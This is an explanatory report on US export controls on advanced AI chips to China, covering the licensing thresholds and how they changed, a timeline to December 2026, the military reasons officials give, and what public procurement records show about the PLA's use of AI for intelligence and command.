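# China's military AI as a reason for US chip export controls

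## What does the United States restrict, and through which rules?

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence before selling the most powerful artificial-intelligence chips to anyone in China, and for most of that time it has told them to expect a refusal. Officials defend the policy mainly on military grounds, saying they want to keep the chips from China's armed forces and its intelligence and surveillance services. Related rules cover the machines that make the chips, the memory that goes into them and, since November 2026, Chinese companies' use of the chips in data centres abroad. The Biden administration wrote the first rules and later tightened them. The Trump administration has tightened some parts and loosened others, and since January 2026 it has been willing to consider sales of the H200 chip, which the earlier rules kept out of China.

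### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at the same time. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and running it means multiplying them by other numbers and adding up the results, billions of times. Most of these calculations don't depend on one another, so a chip can do many at once. A laptop's main processor does only a few at a time, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. People still call these chips GPUs because the design grew out of graphics processors for video games; they are also called accelerators. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips at the centre of the dispute, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. "Compute" usually means the amount of calculation that someone has available.

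AI uses computing power for training and inference. To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data, such as text or images, through it and adjusts its parameters slightly after each batch. Training a large model takes thousands of chips and often months. The chips must keep exchanging results, so slow links between them leave hardware idle. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or find a ship in a satellite image. A language model repeatedly reads its parameters from memory as it writes, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed during inference. US regulators have at various times set limits on arithmetic, links and memory, and much of the history of the rules concerns whichever of these they had left unrestricted.

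### Licences and lists

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and grants the licences. BIS announces in advance whether it will judge applications for each kind of goods and each destination with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial. The "chip bans" reported in newspapers are nearly always licence requirements with a presumption of denial. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS these powers, also lets it skip the usual public consultation and put a rule into force on the day it is published. The government can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, and the legal status of chips has changed overnight more than once.

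The United States controls exports to China of chips made abroad, such as those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan, largely through the foreign direct product rule. According to the law firm Covington's guide to the 2022 measures, a foreign-made chip falls under US rules if the chip, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. Almost all advanced chip factories use American tools, so the rule applies to TSMC's work for Chinese designers as well as its work for Nvidia.

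Exporters need a licence to ship to any organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and they usually do not get one. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who goes on the list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The 2022 rule placed extra restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. Four of them had been added in 2015 because officials believed that supercomputers they worked on were used for nuclear-weapons research, and seven in 2021 for supporting China's military or its weapons programmes.

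In a 2021 law, Congress ordered the Defense Department to list the companies it regards as Chinese military companies. Being listed hurts a firm's reputation and its chances of Pentagon business, but does not by itself block chip sales. The Pentagon added the internet company Tencent to the list in January 2025. The US government still later approved Tencent as a buyer of H200 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

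The United States restricted exports for Chinese military use before 2022, but those rules generally applied only when the exporter knew what the goods were for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) argued that military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing on civilian companies and universities for military technology, had made these controls less effective because it was harder to tell which goods would end up in a forbidden use. The 2022 rule therefore applies to the whole country, so a games studio in Shanghai that wants a restricted chip faces the same presumption of denial as a weapons laboratory.

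### The 2022 test and the way round it

BIS wrote a test with two halves in 2022, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both.

One half of the test measured computing speed. A chip met it if the number of operations it could do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to 4,800 or more. Multiplying by bit length adjusts for the fact that chips can typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. The other half measured how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips. A chip met it at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting traffic in both directions but excluding traffic with its working memory.

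Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second by the company's figures. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives a score of 4,992. Its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The drafters very likely based their thresholds on the A100's specifications. Its successor, the H100, scores about 15,800 and has links of 900 gigabytes a second, so it was well over both thresholds.

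The restrictions covered only chips that met both parts of the test, so Nvidia legally avoided them by slowing the links between chips and leaving computing speed unchanged. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. The H800 was an H100 with links at about half the original speed, according to a chip-industry source who spoke to Reuters and is cited in Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China*. *Wafer Wars*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, puts shipments of these modified chips to China in the hundreds of thousands.

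### The 2023 test

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips below its thresholds could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the link test and kept the 4,800 threshold for the score, which it named total processing performance (TPP). Reaching that threshold was now enough on its own to trigger the licence requirement for a data-centre chip. The change covered the A800 and H800, and Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that a senior official confirmed they were the target.

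A single ceiling invites another dodge, which is to buy a larger number of smaller chips. BIS could have lowered the ceiling to 1,600, but that would have swept in discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in its explainer on the rule. So BIS added a measure of performance density: TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. Under the 2023 rule a data-centre chip needs a licence if

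- its TPP is 4,800 or more, or
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its density is 5.92 or more.

For chips just below these limits, the seller need only notify BIS and wait 25 days for an answer. This applies to data-centre chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres don't need a full licence, but the most powerful gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, also require notification.

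The density limit covers powerful chip designs that have been made smaller to stay under the TPP ceiling. If an H100 were cut into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of just under 4,000, which is below the ceiling. But each would still need a licence, because its area would shrink by the same factor as its TPP, leaving the density at about 19, more than three times the limit. Mounting several weak chips on one circuit board does not avoid the restrictions either, because the whole board counts as one device.

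Chipmakers could still comply with the 2023 rule by spreading limited processing power over a large piece of silicon, though this is a wasteful way to make a chip. Nvidia did this with the H20, its next model for China, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power on a piece of silicon the same size. The H20's total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368 and its performance density is about 2.9, just below the 2,400 and 3.2 at which notification requirements would have begun. The rule set no limit on memory or links between chips, so Nvidia kept both fast, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. This made the H20 good for inference despite being poor for training.

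BIS also extended its controls to Chinese companies abroad. The 2022 rule had covered shipments to China and Macau. The 2023 rule added 43 countries, and it required a licence anywhere in the world if the buyer, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In CSET's examples, BIS would probably refuse an H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, approve one for a French cloud company there, and weigh an application from a Tencent subsidiary in Germany on its merits. Neither rule stopped Chinese firms from renting time on chips owned by others. CSET noted this gap at once, but BIS addressed it only in November 2026.

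### The 2026 exception

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept its 2023 thresholds and added a second, higher pair. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second can get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory at 4,800 gigabytes a second, is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X is only just within them, with a TPP of roughly 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes a second by its maker's figures. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips far exceed them.

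The exporter must meet several conditions, including laboratory testing in the United States and a bar on military users. Another condition limits total shipments of a product to China to half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. This affects the earlier practice of designing chips for China, because a model that Nvidia sells only there has no US sales, so its limit is zero.

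The table applies to Chinese buyers that are not on the Entity List. The TPP figures are calculated from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Legal status for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed since August 2022; presumption of denial from October 2022; eligible for case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Same as the A100 |
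| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free of the licence requirement until 23 October 2023; presumption of denial since then, with the 2026 exception of little use because of the cap |
| H800 | about 15,800 | about half the H100's | Same as the A800 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free of the licence requirement until April 2025; licence needed since then, with the government willing to grant it from July 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Presumption of denial from its launch; case-by-case review since 15 January 2026 |

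### Timeline to December 2026

- August 2022. The government told Nvidia by letter that the A100 and the forthcoming H100 needed licences for China.
- 7 October 2022. BIS issued the first general rule, which also restricted chipmaking equipment and parts for Chinese supercomputers. The chip provisions took effect on 21 October.
- 17 October 2023. BIS replaced the link test with performance density and extended the controls to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The rule was due to start in mid-November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that it applied at once to the A100, A800, H100 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).
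- 2 December 2024. BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on, and of more kinds of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List.
- January 2025. In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that sorted countries into tiers and also covered the parameters of some advanced models. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.
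- April 2025. The government told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory or link speed, now needed a licence. Sales stopped.
- May 2025. BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The rule stayed on the books for another year and a half.
- July 2025. The government reversed course on the H20 and told Nvidia that it would grant licences.
- November 2025. BIS suspended a six-week-old rule that had extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the pause to run until 9 November 2026.
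- December 2025. President Trump said that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers.
- 15 January 2026. The H200 rule took effect on the day of its publication.
- 31 May 2026. BIS reminded exporters that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences. As Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, that requirement dates from 2023, so the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule had never lifted it.
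- 14 July 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).
- 15 November 2026. BIS released a rule on remote access and credited the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). From 19 November exporters need a licence for chips that they know will go to data centres anywhere that provide significant compute to Chinese companies; the rule also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
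- 17 November 2026. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping chips of the H200's generation to China, and gave no reason. The licensing policy itself did not change.
- 3 December 2026. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was necessary, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, as Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported.

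Beijing was already denouncing the package in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). In December, Congress held a hearing with Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the month before. Criticism from both parties over whether Nvidia's leadership had obeyed the export laws then pushed lawmakers to back the bills, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026), though on 9 December they were still not law. The bills would have little immediate effect on Blackwell chips, since BIS already presumes denial. But BIS made every change in the timeline under powers that let it undo the change just as quickly, and a statute would take away the administration's freedom to do for Blackwell what it did for the H20 and the H200.

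## What military dangers do officials give as the reason?

Officials gave four reasons for the first rule in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in its press release that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to produce advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction; to make military decisions faster and more accurate; to improve autonomous military systems; and to commit human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, described his job as keeping sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services".

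### The dangers in the 2022 rule

In the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China used advanced computing to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and for hypersonic and other missiles, and to analyse the effects of weapons on a battlefield. Modelling a nuclear explosion takes a great deal of arithmetic, so faster chips help. BIS also cited a 2021 forecast by US intelligence agencies that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within ten years.

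BIS's examples of autonomous systems were radar, signals intelligence, jamming and "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which software recognises an unfamiliar enemy signal and works out how to counter it. They did not include drones that choose their own targets, which most people probably think of first. BIS also wrote that China used AI to monitor and track its citizens without regard for basic rights. It made human rights one of the grounds for refusing a licence, so the policy has never been based only on military concerns.

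BIS said China was already doing all these things. It gave little public evidence, and much of that was about supercomputers. Besides the suspected nuclear-weapons sites, it cited five organisations added to the Entity List in 2019 for their military ties and their work on exascale machines, which do a billion billion calculations a second. It did not name any system or unit that used AI in command or in weapons.

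Missile and space technology looks like a weaker reason for the controls than the other dangers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and is generally hawkish on China, concluded in *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023) that China already led the world in this technology and that tighter US export controls were unlikely to affect its innovation there. The commission was more worried about AI, where it found that China had made rapid progress in defence applications by drawing on commercial advances.

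### A lead in AI as an aim of its own

Three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a much broader reason. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States had until then used a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He valued computing for economic growth and scientific discovery as well as for its military uses. He also took the sanctions on Russia as proof that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time, as well as prevent sales.

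Sullivan called his approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strong protection for a few technologies critical to national and economic security, according to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026). The set of protected technologies could grow, though. Estevez later said that the threat and the technology defined the yard, and that technology changes.

Keeping chips from China's military and keeping the US lead in AI can justify the same rule, but they have different implications for an ordinary commercial sale. A chip sold to a Shanghai hospital undermines the first aim only if the military gets the chip or something made with it, but it does some harm to the second wherever it is, because it adds to China's total computing power.

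Three weeks after the rule, Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez said at an event at CNAS, a Washington think tank, that BIS's actions were "purely about national security" and had nothing to do with the economic destruction of China (CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, transcript, 2022). Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, asked whether he had considered that the rule might hurt China's economy more than its military. Estevez answered that this could be a consideration but that national security would override it, and that the rule covered only the top end of the chip business.

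At the same event, he also used Sullivan's reasoning. He said the United States was no longer trying to keep two generations ahead and was "now just trying to keep ahead". When Paul Scharre of CNAS asked whether the limit on chips would rise as the technology improved, Estevez said he expected it to stay where it was. A fixed limit can be defended on military grounds, because a chip that is good enough to help design a weapon stays good enough after a better one comes out. But it also widens the gap every year between what Chinese companies and everyone else may buy, which is what Sullivan had asked for. Either aim fits the government's stated intent since 2018, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes as restricting China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, and curtailing its access to the computing and AI that depend on them.

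### How the emphasis changed after 2022

CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology* is the transcript of a talk Estevez gave in January 2025, in his last days in office. He said the chip controls had all been about impeding China's ability to build large language models that could threaten the United States and its allies. BIS had not given language models as a reason when it issued the rule in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Estevez still listed command, targeting, logistics and autonomous warfare, but he added cyberattacks and biological development, two dangers he said would come from the next generations of models.

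He also conceded that the controls would not stop China from developing such models. He said China was free to modernize its military, but "they just shouldn't be doing it with our stuff". This is a different kind of reason, because someone could hold it even if the controls made no difference to the PLA's strength.

Under President Trump's second administration, officials used export controls as bargaining chips in trade negotiations, The Wire China reported in 2025. Sullivan objected that the most advanced AI would give military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender, and that the controls should not be negotiable. The Bureau of Industry and Security named no particular military use when it announced its November 2026 rule on remote access. It described the danger only as technology "exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security", and also committed to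 promoting American technology around the world for legitimate commercial purposes.

Members of Congress have kept the military language and often go further than the officials did. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, spoke in March 2026 of "winning the AI Arms Race". The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) reports him saying AI chips drove everything on the battlefields in Iran, Russia and Ukraine and shaped decisions about who strikes first with nuclear weapons. In the same release, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said the bill would also protect American jobs and industry. Moolenaar welcomed the November rule partly because it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*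 (2026). Democrats have pushed in the same direction. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes their pressure on Trump over his dealings with China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September.

### The argument, step by step

Officials seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from their statements and those of their supporters, it runs like this:

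1. AI adds to military power. Estevez predicted in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, a 2026 interview, that AI would drive future operations through autonomy, faster command and faster logistics. He compared better chips to better radar. People argue about how large the gain is, and very few deny that there is one.

2. China's military will adopt it. The Pentagon reported in 2022 that PLA strategists thought AI necessary for processing information faster and gaining an advantage in decisions, and that the PLA was exploring attacks by "intelligent swarms", according to CSIS's *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*. The ambition isn't in doubt. How far the PLA has got, and how well its systems would work in a war, is much less certain.

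3. Advanced AI depends on advanced chips. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing explained that developers need very large numbers of chips like the H200 to build leading AI models. This is well supported for the largest models. It is disputed for military AI, a good deal of which may run on modest hardware.

4. The United States and its allies control the supply. McGuire (2025), in testimony to the House, called the machines that make chips the single most decisive point of leverage over China. The dispute is about how long this will last. Estevez himself expects the controls to lose their purpose once China can make chips as good, and said in 2026 that it had not got there.

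5. Sellers cannot keep military and civilian buyers apart. Sullivan later wrote in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", so that civilian breakthroughs flow directly to the security services and the army. Critics doubt that the flow is so smooth, or think that better intelligence could separate the buyers.

6. So the United States must withhold the chips from the whole country.

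Someone could accept the first five steps and still reject the conclusion because they think the military gain from a blanket refusal is too small to justify the harm to Chinese civilians and American chipmakers. Bateman asked Estevez about this, and Estevez replied that security comes first, but didn't say how much security the controls provide.

### Can sellers tell the army from other buyers?

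The best-known evidence comes from *Silicon Twist*, a study CSET released a few months before the first rule. CSET examined 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips. American companies, including Nvidia, Intel and Xilinx (now part of AMD), had designed nearly all of the chips. CSET also looked for orders of high-end chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei's HiSilicon and found none.

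The military buyers gave every contract to one of seven Chinese intermediaries rather than to Nvidia or Intel. None of the seven was on the Entity List or on a separate US list of military end users, so an American chip designer might not have known where its product would end up. The designer probably wouldn't have broken any rule either, since CSET judged that likely none of the 97 chips had needed an export licence. Graphics processors were not controlled at the time, and the rule on military end users did not cover chips that were made abroad and shipped from there.

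Ninety-seven chips is very few, since training a large model takes thousands. The records are contracts, which show more than tenders would but not what the army did with the chips. CSET established that the PLA could buy American designs through ordinary traders, but it is harder to say why those traders were not on any list. CSET blamed the nature of the task, which it compared to "whack-a-mole", because chips are hard to track and a buyer can turn to another supplier when one is blocked. The finding fits equally well with the explanation that the US government had hardly looked. Ryan Fedasiuk, the CSET study's lead author, told the news site FedScoop that "this is a resource problem" and that the government needed more analysts who could read Chinese.

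CSET also described a second route, which is harder to block with a list. The PLA often buys finished AI systems from Chinese universities and private companies, which develop them on American-designed chips, so it benefits without owning the chips. An inspector could confirm that every chip was in the right building with its registered owner and still not know whether a model trained there was going to a missile unit.

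CSET recommended that the United States base its controls on the technical features of chips and agree on them with allies. It warned that a full embargo on AI chips to China would alienate Taiwan and South Korea and could badly damage the American chip industry. China accounted for about a quarter of world demand for AI chips at the time. The October rule followed the advice to use technical features, but BIS issued it before the allies had agreed and applied it to all of China.

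The official reasons can support a case for restricting only military users. If the danger is the PLA, the controls should apply to the PLA and its suppliers, and companies should still be able to sell to a Chinese bank or games studio. Estevez made a limited version of this argument in 2026, when he explained why he had decided against automatically extending Entity List restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies. He said that some affiliates were harmless, and that cutting off sales to them could hurt American and allied firms and even national security. He preferred to have his staff investigate and list the companies that deserved it. He did not extend this reasoning to the most powerful chips, and said that he would not have allowed sales of the H200. The Trump administration's exception for that chip, which bars military users, partly follows the approach of restricting only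 the military.

Such a system depends on inspections, which in China need the government's cooperation. In 2022 BIS complained that it often didn't get that cooperation. It announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, the company would go on an "Unverified List", and after a further 60 days could move to the Entity List. Estevez had one export control officer in Beijing at the time, though he said US intelligence agencies and allies supported that officer. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also called military-civil fusion a "unique challenge" to export controls, even though it found China's defence industry to be dominated by state monopolies and plagued by inefficiency. That finding suggests that not every civilian invention flows directly into the defence industry.

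A well-staffed blacklist could probably have caught more intermediaries than the United States was catching in 2020, but it would have done little about companies that buy chips for themselves and sell software to the army. That gap is the better argument for country-wide controls. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick argue for limits using more recent PLA procurement documents, which are relevant to how much the gap matters.

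### Buying time for rules

Some officials had another aim that BIS did not include in its published reasons. The Japan Times reported in May 2023 that the Pentagon and the National Security Council had a "second agenda: arms control". The theory was that if the Chinese military could not get the chips, its work on AI weapons might slow, giving governments time to agree on rules for AI in sensors, missiles and cyberweapons.

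This gives the delay a different purpose. Sullivan's aim is to keep a lead for as long as possible, while a delay meant to allow negotiation is useful only if the negotiators make good use of it. The two aims also conflict. A country that is behind has reason to suspect that any limit will keep it behind, and a country that has worked to get ahead may not want to give up its lead.

In 2023 Sullivan said the White House would seek a global accord to prevent AI from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. The Washington Times (2024) reported that his colleague Tarun Chhabra said in June 2024 that China did not accept the American policy on this. Later that year, after what CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) calls "a year of grinding diplomacy", Xi agreed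 with Biden that humans would always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons.

The agreement was real but narrow, and there is no public evidence that the chip controls helped bring it about. It did not cover the missiles, sensors and cyberweapons that officials had talked about in 2023. In May 2026 CNAS was still urging Trump to raise military AI with Xi, and suggested modest steps to prevent accidents. Others oppose limits on AI altogether, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who accept in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI could greatly amplify a state's power.

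### Beijing's objection

The Chinese government regularly responds that Washington defines national security too broadly and uses it to hold back a competitor. The supply-chain complaint that Chow reported in July 2026 is separate and concerns harm to other countries' trade.

Some Americans agree with at least part of this. When the first rule came out, Jordan Schneider, host of the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, raised the possibility in *New Chip Export Controls Explained* that America simply wanted a long-term economic edge. In *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, Wilkins (2026) argues that lawmakers use "national security" as a vague term for protecting an American-led economic order. The best evidence for the charge is Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead, Moolenaar's mention of jobs, and Washington's use of the controls in trade talks.

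An economic motive doesn't make the military one false, and the 2022 rule was narrower than a plan to cripple Chinese industry would have been. Estevez said it still let China make the older chips used in washing machines and car airbags. Beijing's position on telling civilian buyers from military ones is also weak. The PLA bought through civilian traders, and Estevez said in 2022 that the Chinese authorities had not cooperated with checks that could have shown which buyers were harmless.

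## How does China's military use AI for intelligence and command?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants AI to sort through what its satellites, radars, ships and web searches collect, and to help officers decide how to respond. It has published thousands of requests for software and equipment of this kind. There is much less public evidence of finished systems that troops use. The clearest cases of the Chinese state using AI are in hacking, online propaganda and domestic surveillance.

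### The doctrine

Chinese leaders divide the PLA's modernization into three stages. Mechanization means modern machines, informatization means connecting them through networks and data, and intelligentization means building AI into command, sensing and weapons. The stages overlap, and one of China's official goals for 2027 is to speed up all three together, according to the latest of the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress, the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

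PLA doctrine holds that information decides modern wars. An army has "information dominance" when it can gather, move and use information while stopping its opponent from doing the same. PLA theorists want to paralyse an opponent by striking the communications networks, sensors and command posts that a modern force depends on. An aircraft carrier that can't receive orders or find its targets is of little use for a while, even if it is still afloat. The Pentagon wrote in 2022 that this idea, called system destruction warfare, was probably China's "principal theory guiding its way of war", according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026).

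The weak points of an opponent's system are hard to find because they move around and the opponent hides them. Since 2021 PLA writers have promoted a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which a network of sensors and command posts finds those points and brings together whatever forces can hit them. The PLA wants AI to analyse the data fast enough for this to work. It has the United States in mind as the opponent and mainly plans for a war over Taiwan. The American armed forces also use AI for similar purposes in their Maven Smart System, and Ukraine and Israel have systems of their own.

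### More than 9,000 requests

The study by Probasco and colleagues at CSET is the best public guide to what the PLA wants. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related documents that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, nearly all of them tenders, requests for price quotations or notices of an intention to buy. They used keywords and an OpenAI language model to pick these out of a larger set of procurement documents, and used the model to translate them. The researchers then read a large share of the documents and checked the Chinese originals. They left most requests for robots, vehicles, chips and satellites to later papers.

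CSET's definition of "AI-related" includes data collection and any hardware that might support AI, so the 9,000 documents don't represent 9,000 AI systems. The documents are all public, and none of them is for a major weapon. CSET didn't count requests by type, because many were vague or covered several tasks, so when it reports "many" requests for something, that is a judgement from reading the documents. Other researchers can't easily check these judgements, since the documents have gone offline and CSET doesn't cite them individually.

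Most of the tenders had small budgets, and their deadlines were often only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is running many cheap trials and expects a good number to fail. China's state arms conglomerates have struggled with this technology, and the PLA probably advertises openly because it wants bids from commercial firms. But many of the tenders excluded companies that had been in business for less than three years.

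PLA buyers asked for decision support systems at every level of command. These systems gather and analyse information and propose options to a commander, who decides. For senior leaders, the buyers wanted software to search news, social media and business data and predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters. For lower levels of command, they wanted help with choosing targets and with passing data quickly from reconnaissance units to firing units. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

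The requested software would translate Ukrainian and English documents, recognise important leaders' voices in recordings, and write weekly and monthly reports for intelligence analysts. Commercial AI already does most of these jobs well, so these requests are probably among the easiest to fill.

Detecting submarines is much harder. American submarines are quieter than Chinese ones and could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan. Sonar operators have to pick a faint sound out of a noisy sea, and the way sound travels depends on the water's temperature and salinity. PLA buyers therefore asked for models of ocean noise, salinity and underwater temperature, algorithms that recognise a vessel by its sound, and the data storage and computing to support this work. Fisheries scientists and weather forecasters use the same kinds of data, and Probasco and colleagues assume a military purpose because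 the PLA is the buyer. The requests are better evidence of a weakness than of a strength. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study based partly on interviews with foreign officers who have dealt with the PLA at sea and in the air, calls submarine warfare and detection the Chinese navy's "Achilles heel".

The PLA wanted to calculate satellites' orbits, detect when one behaved unusually and identify what it was carrying. The evidence for AI is weaker here because the requests were short, and Probasco and colleagues couldn't always tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects.

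The cyber requests have a similar problem, since most of those for running and securing networks didn't mention AI explicitly. One buyer wanted a system that would lure intruders into decoys and trace them to their origin. Another wanted to test the strength of several encryption methods, including what was probably a standard the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. The CSET researchers suspect that the PLA may have old intercepted messages it still wants to read.

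### From satellite to commander

Suppose the PLA is looking for an American destroyer east of Taiwan. No public source describes a complete Chinese system for this, but the tenders and the Pentagon's description of China's sensors suggest how such a system would work.

1. A satellite takes pictures of the sea. By the end of 2024 China had more than 500 satellites that could collect intelligence, according to the Department of War. (Elsewhere in the same document it gives 359 for January 2024, with 67 launches that year, so the two totals probably use different definitions.) Nearly all of the pictures show empty water. An image-recognition model marks the few shapes that look like ships, which would take human analysts far longer.

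2. Software compares each shape with other data. Most merchant ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. China also has long-range radars that can probably detect ships well out into the western Pacific, and ships and aircraft that listen for radar and radio signals. A large vessel that broadcasts nothing but gives off military radar signals is probably a warship. This matching is called data fusion, and PLA buyers asked for it again and again.

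3. The software predicts where the ship will go. A destroyer at 30 knots covers 30 nautical miles in an hour, so an old position soon becomes useless. The system has to estimate the new one and point another sensor at it.

4. A decision support system proposes what to do, for example which missile units are in range and in what order they should fire. An officer in a joint command centre chooses.

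5. After a strike, someone has to find out whether it worked. Only a few of the tenders covered this. The Department of War expects the PLA to struggle to assess damage quickly enough to recommend a second strike.

AI helps most in the first three steps, where it does a lot of routine recognition. The fourth step is harder to judge from outside, because a plan that looks sensible on a screen can still fail in a war. Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to have serious trouble with targets it hasn't planned for, and a moving ship is usually one of those. They deliberately looked for Chinese weaknesses, to balance studies that focus on strengths, but the Pentagon has reached a similar view on damage assessment.

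### DeepSeek

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading language model that anyone could download and run. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reported dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts, but a contract award doesn't show that the tools were delivered or worked.

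CSET's 9,000 documents are a small share of PLA procurement. The Jamestown Foundation estimates that the army's procurement website carries about 25,000 notices a day, so 9,000 would be less than half a day's worth, though CSET may have counted differently.

Reuters separately reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and tenders at about the same time, in a report that the Taipei Times reprinted. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned its Chinese rival Qwen. It could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders or establish whether all the products existed.

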